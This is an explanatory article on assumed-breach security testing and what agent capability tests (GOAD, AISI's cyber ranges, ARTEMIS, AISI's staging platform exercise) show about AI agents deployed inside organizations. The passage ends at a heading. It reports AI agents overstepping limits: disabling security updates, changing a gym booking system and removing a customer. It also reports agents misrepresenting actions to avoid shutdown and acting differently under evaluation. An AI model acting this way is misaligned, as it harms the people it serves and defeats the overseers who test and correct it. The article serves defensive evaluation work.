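# Assumed-breach starting positions in AI agent evaluations and what they show about internally deployed AI

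## How penetration tests choose where the attacker starts

Assumed breach is a convention in computer security testing in which the tester skips the break-in, starts inside the organization's network, often with an ordinary employee's account, and tries to reach something valuable from there. The convention developed around human attackers, but it also describes the situation of AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that plan a task and carry it out by running commands, reading files and sending messages. An agent that works inside an organization is in the assumed-breach position from its first day, because the organization gives it access. How far agents can get from that position, and whether they would try, became practical questions in 2025 and 2026 through planned tests and incidents. Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from penetration testing.

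### Forms of test

In a penetration test, testers attack an organization's systems with its permission to find out how a real attacker could get past the defences. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery and attack form a loop, because each successful attack shows the testers more of the network to target. Testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses, because several small flaws exploited in sequence can give more access than any one of them alone.

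Penetration tests differ in their starting position, which is everything the attacker has when the test begins: accounts, a place on the network, knowledge, tools, instructions and a budget of time or money. An external test starts outside the network, usually on the internet, with public information such as domain registrations and server names. The testers scan for machines that respond, then look for a way past the firewall.

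For an internal test, the NIST handbook has testers play either a trusted insider or an attacker who has already got through the perimeter. The second is the assumed-breach test. The two scenarios differ mainly in what the attacker knows. Unlike an intruder who has just arrived, an employee or contractor knows where the valuable files are and has a reason to be on the network. Both versions can use granted credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that the organization gives testers at the start so that they don't have to steal them. Testers normally get an ordinary user's credentials and information, but Scarfone and colleagues allow for anything up to a network administrator's rights. They also advise running the external test first when the same people do both, because the external result would lose its value if the testers had already seen the inside.

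A full red-team exercise covers the whole attack, from initial research to exit, and the defenders don't know that it is under way. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for such exercises at financial firms, requires at least twelve weeks of active testing, with a schedule for getting in, moving through the systems and leaving them (ECB, 2025). Some attackers have longer than that, so if the testers get stuck or run short of time, the firm may give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, provided that the test's supervisors approve it and somebody logs it. With that access, the exercise becomes an assumed-breach test partway through. The log matters because the team's failure to get in unaided in the time it had is also part of the finding.

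### Why testers skip the break-in

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) place the assumed-breach test between the automated vulnerability scan, which is broad, shallow and easy for defenders to notice, and the red-team exercise, which quietly pursues a single goal. The assumed-breach tester tries to find as many weaknesses as possible but has to chain them together to do it, typically aiming to become the administrator of the whole network. They give two reasons for starting inside the network: an attacker will get in eventually, and testers use their time better on what happens afterwards. In their replication report for the same paper, Happe and Cito (2026) add that security testing is so expensive that organizations do not run these simulations regularly, which makes skipping the weeks of break-in work even more attractive.

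A simple formula shows what the shortcut does:

P(reach the asset) = P(get in) × P(reach the asset | inside)

The vertical bar means "given that the attacker is". The equation is exact if the attacker must get inside before reaching the asset. If a payroll database could be reached directly from the internet, the equation would need another term. An external test or a red-team exercise provides evidence about both factors. An assumed-breach test sets P(get in) to 1 and measures only P(reach the asset | inside).

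| Form of test | What the attacker starts with | Tests entry? | Tests what follows entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Public information | Yes | Only if the testers get in |
| Assumed breach | A foothold on the internal network | No, fixed at 1 | Yes |
| Granted credentials | A working account with known rights | No, fixed at 1 | Yes, for that account |
| Insider scenario | An account and an insider's knowledge | No, fixed at 1 | Yes, for that role |
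| Full red team | Public information and research on likely attackers | Yes, until a leg-up | Yes |

The two factors can differ greatly in the same organization. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes one such case, a red-team exercise of about three months at a critical infrastructure operator. The team began with no knowledge of the organization's technology and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security control that the team had not known about stopped both. Someone else's earlier security testing had left behind a web shell, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands on a server, and the team eventually got in through that.

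The web server's account had more administrative rights than it needed, which let the team read a shared drive holding the home folders of hundreds of users. There the team found 61 private keys and a file with a working password in plain text. Two of the accounts it now controlled had full rights on hundreds of servers, and within a week of entry it had moved to several of them. If someone had deleted the forgotten file that the team used to get in, an external test might have ended with the failed phishing and a reassuring report, even though the internal network was just as weak.

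Assuming the breach leaves P(get in) unknown, so the result doesn't show how likely the whole attack is or whether an organization's staff would open the email. It also removes the traces of a break-in that could alert defenders. In CISA's exercise, the defenders started hunting after the agency notified them of the vulnerability the team had used, and over several weeks they reduced the team's access to four machines. A tester who begins with a valid account doesn't set off such a hunt, which can make P(reach the asset | inside) look higher than it would be for a real intruder. Limited testing time has the opposite effect because, as Scarfone and colleagues point out, attackers can take as long as they need and testers can't.

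The result is also hard to read as a probability. It depends on which account the tester starts with, such as a receptionist's or an administrator's, and a single test is only one trial. If the tester reaches the asset, a path exists, but a failure shows only that this tester didn't find one from that account on that attempt.

### A small office network

Suppose a firm has twenty laptops, a file server and a payroll server, and the asset is the payroll records. The tester receives the receptionist's account. On the receptionist's laptop, a backup program runs every night with administrator rights, and through an oversight any user can edit the script it runs. The tester adds a line to the script and by morning has administrator rights on the laptop. Gaining more rights on a system than you started with is called privilege escalation.

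An administrator of the laptop can read the passwords stored on it. One belongs to the technician who repaired it last month, whose account can log in to every machine in the firm. The tester uses that password to log in to the file server and then the payroll server. Using access to one machine or account to reach others in the same network is called lateral movement. Every step here relies on access that somebody granted too freely, so the tester doesn't need an exotic software flaw.

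The remedy is least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its task needs. If ordinary users cannot edit the backup script, the intruder is stopped at the laptop. If the technician's account works on laptops but not on the payroll server, the intruder is stopped later, before reaching payroll. Neither change makes it harder to trick the receptionist into opening a bad attachment, so P(get in) stays the same. In an invented example, if an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of getting in over a year and an 80 per cent chance of reaching payroll from there, the overall chance is 8 per cent. If tighter rights reduce the 80 per cent to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 2 per cent.

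### An AI agent starts inside

Now suppose the same firm sets up an AI agent to sort invoices and gives it an account, access to the file server and permission to send email. This is internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside an organization for its own work. The organization may also be the company that built the system. The firm has already given the agent access, so its chance of getting in, P(get in), is 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. The usual complaint against assumed-breach tests, that they give the attacker something a real one might never obtain, therefore doesn't apply.

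The agent's position is close to what security agencies mean by an insider. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* uses the term for anyone who has or had "authorized access" to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include someone to whom the organization has supplied a computer or network access. The threat is that the insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm, so the definition depends on authorization and does not require a motive. Read literally, it covers only people, and CISA has not clearly settled whether it includes software. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, the new material on AI dealt with its use to manipulate or deceive, not with AI systems as possible insiders. Several practitioners quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities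 on Radar* (2026) said that this left out the more urgent problem. Some of them work for companies that sell tools for managing accounts, so they have an interest in a wide definition. But CISA had already gone some way towards one in May 2026, when it joined five other agencies in publishing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which describes how an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat".

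An insider position is not yet an attack. Most employees who could reach the payroll records never try to, and the same may be true of most agents. For an agent, then, the factor that matters in place of entry is the attempt:

P(agent reaches the asset) = P(agent attempts it) × P(reach the asset | inside and attempting)

"The asset" here means something outside the agent's permission. Three quite different threats can lead to the attempt.

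An outsider may hijack the agent, commonly through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page and the model treats it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, acquires the agent's rights through it, and then alters contracts and approves payments. In the logs, these actions look like the trusted agent's normal work. Security people call this old pattern the confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a party with many rights to act for them. The outsider still has to reach the agent but no longer needs an account.

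The agent may also use forbidden means to do its own task, with no attacker involved and no wish to do harm. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case outside the laboratory, an ABC News report about an AI assistant that modified a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. It was apparently working for a customer rather than the gym, so the case is evidence about specification gaming but not about agents in an insider position.

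The agent may instead have harmful aims that neither its user nor an attacker gave it, and may hide them. The agencies say less about this case. They write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and mention agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down or conceal a vulnerability they have found. A capacity to deceive is far from a settled aim to do damage, and the guidance describes no workplace incident of this kind.

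Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. The distinction matters little for access rights, because a payroll server that rejects the agent's account rejects it in all three cases. It matters a great deal for reducing the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action. For example, filtering incoming email may stop a hijacker but will do nothing about an agent that cuts corners on an honest request.

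### Where the comparison strains

A penetration tester is one person, or a small team, with a known account. An organization can run hundreds of copies of an agent, and some agents start sub-agents of their own. A test with a single attacker on a single account doesn't measure the risks this creates. Behaviour that is rare in one run can become likely across many. If each of 1,000 runs had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting something forbidden, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Independence is doubtful, since the copies share a model and often the same instructions. If they tend to go wrong together, the chance of any attempt is lower, but many copies would make the attempt at once. Agents can also affect one another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised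 sub-agent can spread malicious intent to the rest through the trust between them.

Agents also work at machine speed. In CISA's exercise, the defenders formally declared an incident a week after the vulnerable site was taken off the internet. They could still push the red team back after that because the red team was human too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that AI agents can act faster than humans can monitor them. A defence that relies on noticing an intruder between steps may therefore look more effective in a test with human attackers than it would be against an agent.

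Shared accounts are probably the worst fit, because a penetration test depends on knowing who did what. The agencies warn against organizations letting several agents use the same secret key, partly because a thief who steals it can impersonate the agents. An agent on a shared account also starts with every right that any of the others needs, so its starting position is wider than its task, and the log may not show which agent acted. Separate accounts do not prevent every harm. Chu points out that a combination of actions can cause harm even when the agent had permission to take each one. For example, one agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and pass a summary to a second agent, which is allowed to send it to a supplier. That sequence involves no privilege escalation that anyone could detect.

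### Capability and propensity

Each of the two factors in the agent's formula needs a different kind of test. A capability test measures what an agent can do when told to do it. Testers put the agent on a network, instruct it to reach the asset and see how far it gets, which helps estimate P(reach the asset | inside and attempting). To help estimate P(agent attempts it), testers use a propensity test, which measures what an agent chooses to do when nobody has told it to cross a boundary. Happe and Cito call their study, in which language models attacked a simulated company network on instruction, a "Capability Evaluation". Success in such a study doesn't show whether the same model would ever start an attack on its own during an ordinary task such as sorting invoices.

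In the office network, the two tests could use the same machines and the same account. For the capability test, the testers tell the agent to obtain the payroll records, and for the propensity test they tell it to finish the monthly invoice report. In the propensity test, they put one of the report's figures on a server the agent isn't allowed to open and leave the technician's password in a script it can read. Then they watch whether the agent reports the obstacle or uses the password. An agent that reports the obstacle may have respected the boundary or may have missed the password, so a clean propensity result means more for a model that has passed the capability test on the same network.

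A hijacked agent only partly fits each of the two definitions, because someone without the authority to do so has told it to cross the boundary. Evaluators test for this threat by planting hostile text and counting how often the agent obeys it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated, or seem to be. This is a bigger problem for propensity tests than for capability tests, because an agent ordered to attack usually has little reason to hold back, although one that hides its abilities would spoil a capability test too. An agent that behaves well only when it seems to be under observation would pass the invoice test every time, and an agent with harmful aims of its own has the most to gain from doing so.

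## Agents told to attack from inside a network

In capability tests, researchers have ordered agents to attack networks ranging from a training environment full of known weaknesses to a university's live systems. The agents started with quite different access rights, tools and hints, which affects how far each result applies to an agent working inside a company.

The earliest experiments involved one machine at a time. *LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark of twelve virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Each had a weakness that could let an ordinary user become the administrator. The researchers told a language model to become the administrator, ran each command it proposed and gave it the output. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a success rate of 66 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a professional hacker and 25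 per cent for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experiments measured only this step, known as privilege escalation. An attacker on a company network also has to find the other machines, work out which accounts give access to which machines, and keep track of all this for hours.

### A practice Windows network

Happe and Cito, of TU Wien in Vienna, ran the enterprise network study introduced earlier on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a publicly available practice network. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing an organization's accounts and computers, which it groups into domains. A server called the domain controller checks the logins in each domain, so whoever holds the domain administrator's account controls the whole domain. GOAD has five Windows servers in three domains, with many deliberate weaknesses. Happe also mentions simulated users and Microsoft's Defender security software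 in *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a series of posts for the Austrian funding programme netidee. But no human defenders watched the network or responded to the attack.

The agent began with administrator rights on one extra machine inside the network, a Linux computer stocked with attack tools. It had no account in any of the three domains. Its instructions cast it as a professional penetration tester, asked it to take over as many accounts and machines as possible, and named the domain administrator's account as the final goal. It also received several hints:

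- the range of network addresses to attack, with three machines to leave alone
- a list of possible usernames, of the kind an intruder could gather from public sources
- a file of common passwords, for use only against stolen data on its own machine
- the year in which the accounts were created, which is useful to anyone guessing passwords
- advice on the quirks of particular tools, and a warning not to lock accounts with too many wrong guesses

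An AI agent working inside a company usually has a valid account and some knowledge of the business, but nobody has given it a machine full of attack tools or told it to take over the network. The GOAD attacker had the tools and the instruction but no account, so its task was harder at the start than a deployed agent's would be, and easier afterwards. These two differences don't cancel out, and the GOAD score therefore doesn't measure a company's risk.

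The attack machine also had a second network connection, which gave it internet access for downloading updates. The agent was told not to use this connection, but nothing else prevented it from doing so. Happe and Cito point out that anyone repeating the experiment can switch the connection off. The agent's own program ran on a different computer, so the agent couldn't edit its configuration or its logs.

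That program, called Cochise, is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Cochise divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a written plan of the whole attack and chooses the next task. The executor runs commands to carry out that task and reports what it found. It then loses its memory, so any information needed for later tasks has to go into the plan.

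Happe and Cito compared five model setups. OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 served as baselines without extended reasoning. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3, a smaller model that an organization could run on its own hardware, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The last setup used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. The researchers repeated runs of at most two hours until two in a row produced no new accounts or leads. They then gave every setup six runs, the most that any setup had needed.

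Professional penetration testers judged the results. They counted an account as taken only if the agent had extracted its password or had successfully used stolen login data. They recorded a near miss where a trivial mistake had spoiled an attack, and a lead where the agent had written down a workable path but not followed it. Happe's slides give averages per run, which amount to these totals over six runs:

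| Model setup | Accounts taken | Near misses | Unused leads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o | 11 | 11 | 40 | $139.68 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5 | 13 | 33 | $16.20 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 11 | 21 | $15.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 14 | 18 | $1.56 |
| Qwen3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | $11.88 |

An account therefore cost about $13 with o1, about $3 with Gemini and less than $1 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek needed up to twelve hours to take two accounts. Happe concluded that reasoning models "dramatically outperformed" the others. The o1 result supports this, but Gemini's lead of five accounts to two is weak evidence, and Qwen3, also a reasoning model, took no accounts.

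Most failures were simple mistakes. An agent would choose a workable attack and aim it at the wrong server, or retrieve a file containing a clue to a password and miss the clue. Sometimes it obtained stolen login data and passed it to another tool in the wrong format. With the o1 setup, more than a third of the commands were invalid, although the agent often corrected them after reading the error message. The planner also left out details that the executor needed, and in every run it spent a long time on a single approach while neglecting better leads. A human tester watching the agent could have fixed many of these mistakes quickly, which suggests that scores could rise substantially without any change in the agent's access.

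Refusals don't explain the low scores. Happe and Cito saw no sign that the models' ethical safeguards had interfered with the attacks.

### The same network a year later

The models in that study are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the o1 version from December 2024. In December 2025, Happe ran a revised Cochise with Gemini-3-Flash, a small Google model, and the agent took over two of the three domains for one or two euros.

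In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) then ran Gemini-3-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 five times each. Each model compromised at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three of its five runs. Gemini-3-Flash compromised about 16 accounts an hour at 11 cents per account, and Opus about 38 an hour at 74 cents per account. The o1 setup had compromised roughly one account an hour.

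Those hourly rates exaggerate the improvement. An agent that takes over a domain controller can copy every credential stored there, so its count jumps. An agent that stops just short may be nearly as skilled but score a tenth as much. The rates also varied between runs by more than half the average for both models. The number of whole domains taken over is a better measure, and it also shows a large change. In netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Happe wrote that a year earlier such prototypes could compromise some users "under some conditions".

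Part of the gain could come from changes Happe and Cito made to the harness between the two sets of runs, rather than from general ability. GOAD and guides to solving it are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. The researchers looked for signs of this in the o1 runs, such as an agent using a password it could not have obtained during the run, and found none. Happe says the December run "might be over-fitting", although the logs looked reasonable to him.

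An organization that deploys an agent also supplies its harness, so it matters how much the harness contributes to an attack. Happe describes Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which gives the model high-level actions such as "scan the network" instead of a bare command line. With it, small models succeeded in attacks where larger models without it failed entirely. Happe and Cito also tried a minimal software engineering harness on GOAD. It achieved some initial exploitation but didn't get through the later stages. Cochise has only 630 lines of code, a third or less of the core of the other attack systems they measured, and they attribute its offensive capability to the models. They expect tasks to need even less harness as models improve. If they are right, a lack of specialist attack software will limit an agent's reach less.

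Happe considers reliability one of the most important open problems, because a system that "pulls off a perfect hacking run one time out of ten" is not much use to a professional tester. The same system would alarm an organization worried about its own agents, because an intruder that can easily try again needs to succeed only once.

### AISI's simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" represents a company network with about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the final goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal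 database. To reach it, the agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and analyse unfamiliar software.

AISI says the attack chain begins "at the point of initial network access", so the break-in has already happened when the test starts. The agent has the standard tools of a Linux attack machine, some additional tools, and a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. AISI's blog posts mention no company account, and stealing credentials is part of the chain, so the agent probably starts as an intruder with network access rather than an employee with a login. GOAD starts similarly, but The Last Ones is a longer attack over more machines, and its network is divided into sections that separate the agent from the target, whereas GOAD's network is flat.

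In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the whole 32-step chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

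Ten attempts are enough to show that more than one company's models can carry out the attack, but too few to rank models with such similar results. The figures are from the spring of 2026 and probably understate what agents can do now, because AI companies have since released stronger models.

The two Mythos Preview results came from different checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in its training. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range centres on systems that control physical equipment, and no model had solved it before. The earlier checkpoint had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI concludes that results can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release.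 If an organization tested an agent in April and received an updated model under the same name in May, its test result would be for a model it no longer runs.

The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. If the three complete attempts account for 96 of those, the other seven averaged about 18 each. AISI rightly counts those seven as incomplete, but in a real company an intruder more than halfway along such a chain could already hold stolen credentials and control several machines.

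A crude model shows how sensitive complete success is to small improvements. If every step had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of finishing all 32 would be

P(finish) = p^32

A finishing rate of 30 per cent then requires p to be about 96.3 per cent, and a finishing rate of 60 per cent requires about 98.4 per cent. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent would therefore double the number of complete attacks. This calculation doesn't fit the data very well. With p at 96.3 per cent, it predicts an average of 18 completed steps, but the observed average was 22, which suggests that the attempts tended to fail at a few hard steps late in the chain. An AI model that learns to pass one of those steps could improve its score abruptly.

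The results also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) or how much time the agent gets. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens. Happe and Cito's two-hour cap had a similar effect on the o1 setup, which finished with more than six unused leads per run. A company's agent may get fewer tokens or less time for each task, but it may also work every day for months, so it isn't clear whether these tests overstate or understate what it could do.

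### Professionals and agents on a live network

GOAD and The Last Ones both contain a workable attack path by design, so an agent that fails there has missed it. Neither test helps estimate how often real organizations' networks contain such a path. Estimating that requires testing agents on real systems.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) compares ten human professionals, six existing AI agents and the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, on the same university network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Seven subnets were reachable from the internet and five only through the university's VPN, an encrypted connection for authorized users. The test was therefore partly external and partly internal. A vulnerability found in the public subnets isn't evidence about insiders in particular, because an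 outsider could have found it too, and the overall ranking doesn't separate these findings from those in the VPN-only subnets.

Participants also had a different goal, which was to find and prove as many real vulnerabilities as they could, rather than reach a single database at the end of an attack chain. Difficult and serious vulnerabilities earned more credit. This is closer to ordinary penetration testing, and it rewards breadth. ARTEMIS is well suited to that because a supervising agent can start many sub-agents to pursue different leads at the same time. Another component checks each finding before the system submits it.

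ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 per cent of its submissions were valid. Most of the professionals did better than the existing agents, even though some of those agents ran on capable models, so here too the harness made a difference. Some configurations of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The agents reported more false positives (problems that turn out not to exist) than the professionals did, and had more trouble with anything that required clicking through a graphical interface.

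ARTEMIS placed second on only one network, and a different mix of machines could have changed the ranking. More graphical systems would have favoured the humans, and a larger network might have favoured the agents. The evidence is stronger that an agent can find real weaknesses in a network nobody had prepared for it. The study doesn't show that ARTEMIS could have taken over the university's network, because finding nine weaknesses doesn't show that it could link them into an attack path.

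The university's defences were real, but its IT staff knew about the study and approved some flagged activity that they would normally have blocked. This was a reasonable precaution on a network that thousands of people depended on, but it meant that neither the humans nor the agents had to avoid detection as a real intruder would.

### Access that an earlier attacker left behind

The state of the network matters as well as what the evaluator gives the agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, report that one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. RAND calls this a piggy-back attack and warns that agents may be able to exploit a system faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest if its owner has only partly patched it or has not fully dealt with an earlier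 incident.

Human attackers do the same, as the red team in CISA's exercise did with the forgotten web shell. But the possibility is a bigger concern with agents, because an organization can run so many of them on the same systems. An agent that fails to reach the payroll server may still leave behind a new account, a copied password or a changed setting. The next agent then starts with more access than anyone intended, even though its own account and the written access rules haven't changed.

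Which agent comes next also matters. In The Last Ones, the failed attempts seem to have ended at particular hard steps, so a second attempt by the same model might well get stuck in the same place, even if it could resume where the first stopped. A different model may have different weaknesses, and the two together could finish a chain that neither would finish alone. RAND observed this kind of help between different models, but one observation doesn't show how often it happens.

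Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding the GOAD test network after every run because the agent's actions are invasive and destructive. Without rebuilds, the sixth run would start from a network changed by the first five, and an average over the six would not describe any single starting position. An evaluator could also leave the changes in place to measure how much a later agent gains from them. That would be closer to conditions in a company, which can't rebuild its network every time an agent finishes a task.

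RAND adds that leftover access makes attribution harder. If one agent sets up the access and another uses it to take data, logs of the theft will show only the second agent. To learn how that agent got access, an investigator would have to trace it back to an earlier job, possibly done by another model for another department.

### Networks that don't fight back

The lack of defenders is the main reason for caution about all these results. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents are not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. An agent can scan every machine, try an attack that fails in an easily detectable way, and then try another. In a monitored network, the scan alone might lead defenders to stop the attack.

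The effect of leaving out defenders depends on how often they would notice an attack and how quickly they would act. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried an independent 5 per cent chance of a response that ended the attack, an agent that would otherwise finish 60 per cent of the time would finish about 12 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.95^32 ≈ 0.12). The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a capable agent that knew about the monitoring might choose quieter methods or stop after fewer steps. Still, long attacks give defenders many chances to respond, and a test without defenders leaves out all of those chances.

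GOAD is somewhat more demanding. Its security software can interfere with attacks, and too many wrong passwords lock an account. A failed exploit can crash the target machine and close off any attack path through it. Happe and Cito nevertheless compare GOAD to the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. They suggest that harder versions should have fewer vulnerabilities, several stages and active defenders.

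The easy targets also no longer show how much more dangerous the latest model is, because strong and very strong models both score close to the maximum. Models compromise all three GOAD domains in most runs, so Happe and Cito see "little headroom" for measuring further progress. RAND has the same concern about capture-the-flag exercises, short puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and wants evaluations to include active defenders. AISI's shorter cyber tasks have reached a similar point. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Both solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows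 on the ranges.

Because of the missing defences, tests on these ranges did not show whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI found that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, and said that it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Happe's April post for netidee makes a stronger claim than AISI did, saying that, according to AISI, the model can only exploit systems with weak security.

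Monitoring would also affect an intruder and a company's own agent differently. The GOAD agents had to search for accounts and probe machines they had no legitimate reason to access, the sort of activity security software looks for. An invoice agent that opens a finance folder with its own account does nothing unusual until it opens the wrong file. Defenders might catch most of the intruders in a range and still miss that agent. Adding defences to a range while keeping the intruder's starting position would therefore make it a better test of outside attackers, but it could give false reassurance about agents that already have a login.

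AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring, security software on each machine and real-time incident response. It also plans to track how AI-enabled penetration tests perform on real systems. An organization deploying agents would learn most from such a test if some runs began with an ordinary employee's account, because the agent didn't start with one in GOAD or, as far as AISI's posts describe it, in The Last Ones.

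## AISI's test of its own platform from a researcher's account

AISI has run one test that starts from an ordinary staff account, on a copy of the platform its own researchers use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes how the institute's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using AI models to look for misconfigurations, or settings that leave a system less secure than its owners intended. The models found flaws that nobody at the institute knew about, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users.

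### The platform and the starting account

Researchers use the platform to build and run tests of AI models. In June 2026 AISI published a guide to its infrastructure, which it divides into five layers. The Run layer gives a researcher a machine, data, computing power and a way to deploy applications. Isolate confines the tests, which is important because people run untrusted code on the platform. Connect passes requests to the AI companies' models and lets AISI audit them. Evaluate provides the testing software, and Scale provides access to supercomputers.

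The platform runs on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the institute's engineers define it in Python code. Anyone who can read that code can learn a lot about the platform's access rules without logging in.

The exercise took place in staging, a separate copy of the platform that engineers use to try out changes. Staging held no real data and had no connection to production, the version researchers work on, so the agents couldn't disrupt their research. AISI says the findings applied equally to production.

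The assumed attacker began with a researcher's shell access on a developer's virtual machine, so it could run commands there with a researcher's rights. Its goals were to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data and extract credentials. An outsider could get the same access by tricking a researcher into running a malicious file. A dishonest researcher would already have it, and so would a coding agent that a researcher had started from the command line.

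### Three ways of searching

The teams used three methods. For source code analysis, they gave a commercial coding agent a private code repository and asked it to act as a security reviewer. For autonomous probing, they ran a model as an agent in staging, with an ordinary researcher's access, and told it to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. They built this test in Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. For human-steered probing, a security researcher worked with a coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher followed the best leads by hand while the model kept listing others.

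| Method | Human effort | Noise | Usable findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code analysis | Least to start, most overall | Highest, with many exaggerated or unexploitable reports | Some, after experienced engineers had sorted the reports |
| Autonomous probing | More to start, because engineers had to build the test | Lower | The five-step attack chain |
| Human-steered | Most to start, with a person approving every action | Lower | The same attack chain |

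Source code analysis produced the most reports that the models rated "high" or "critical". Engineers who knew the code found that many of these were less serious than the models had suggested, or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design trade-offs, and in others the model had missed a protection elsewhere in the code. Source code analysis was the easiest method to start, but it used the most staff time because only the most experienced engineers could sort its reports reliably.

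A simple sum shows how that can happen:

staff time = set-up time + number of reports × time to check each report

In an invented example, a code review takes an hour to set up and produces 100 reports that each take an hour to check, or 101 hours in total. An autonomous agent takes 40 hours to set up and produces five reports, or 45 hours in total. The agent's reports may also be quicker to check, because an agent that has broken in leaves a record of commands that an engineer can repeat, while a model that has only read the code is making a prediction. This probably explains much of why AISI found the results of the other two methods "more conclusive and actionable".

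A second model can do some of the checking, and the teams used one to filter some of the reports before engineers looked at them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a more elaborate version from a related British exercise, in which nine government organizations scanned their public code over a month. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before, and a person still checked every line. The exercise produced 407 findings, including weaknesses that the organizations already knew about and had protected against. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, before staff costs. The centre concluded that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them.

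AISI refers defenders to a list of questions that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published for organizations considering this kind of work. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC tells organizations to begin by asking what they are trying to achieve. If an organization is worried about its own agents, that goal is a reason not to rely on source code analysis, because a model that reads the code has no starting position on the network. It can find flaws that affect any account, but someone must then work out who could exploit each one. In the government exercise, outsiders could exploit one critical flaw by posting a specially written comment, which let them run their own commands on a government code repository's automation system. That flaw was worth fixing, but it has little to do with what an insider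 can reach. Only autonomous probing and the human-steered method were assumed-breach tests in the strict sense.

### A chain of five steps

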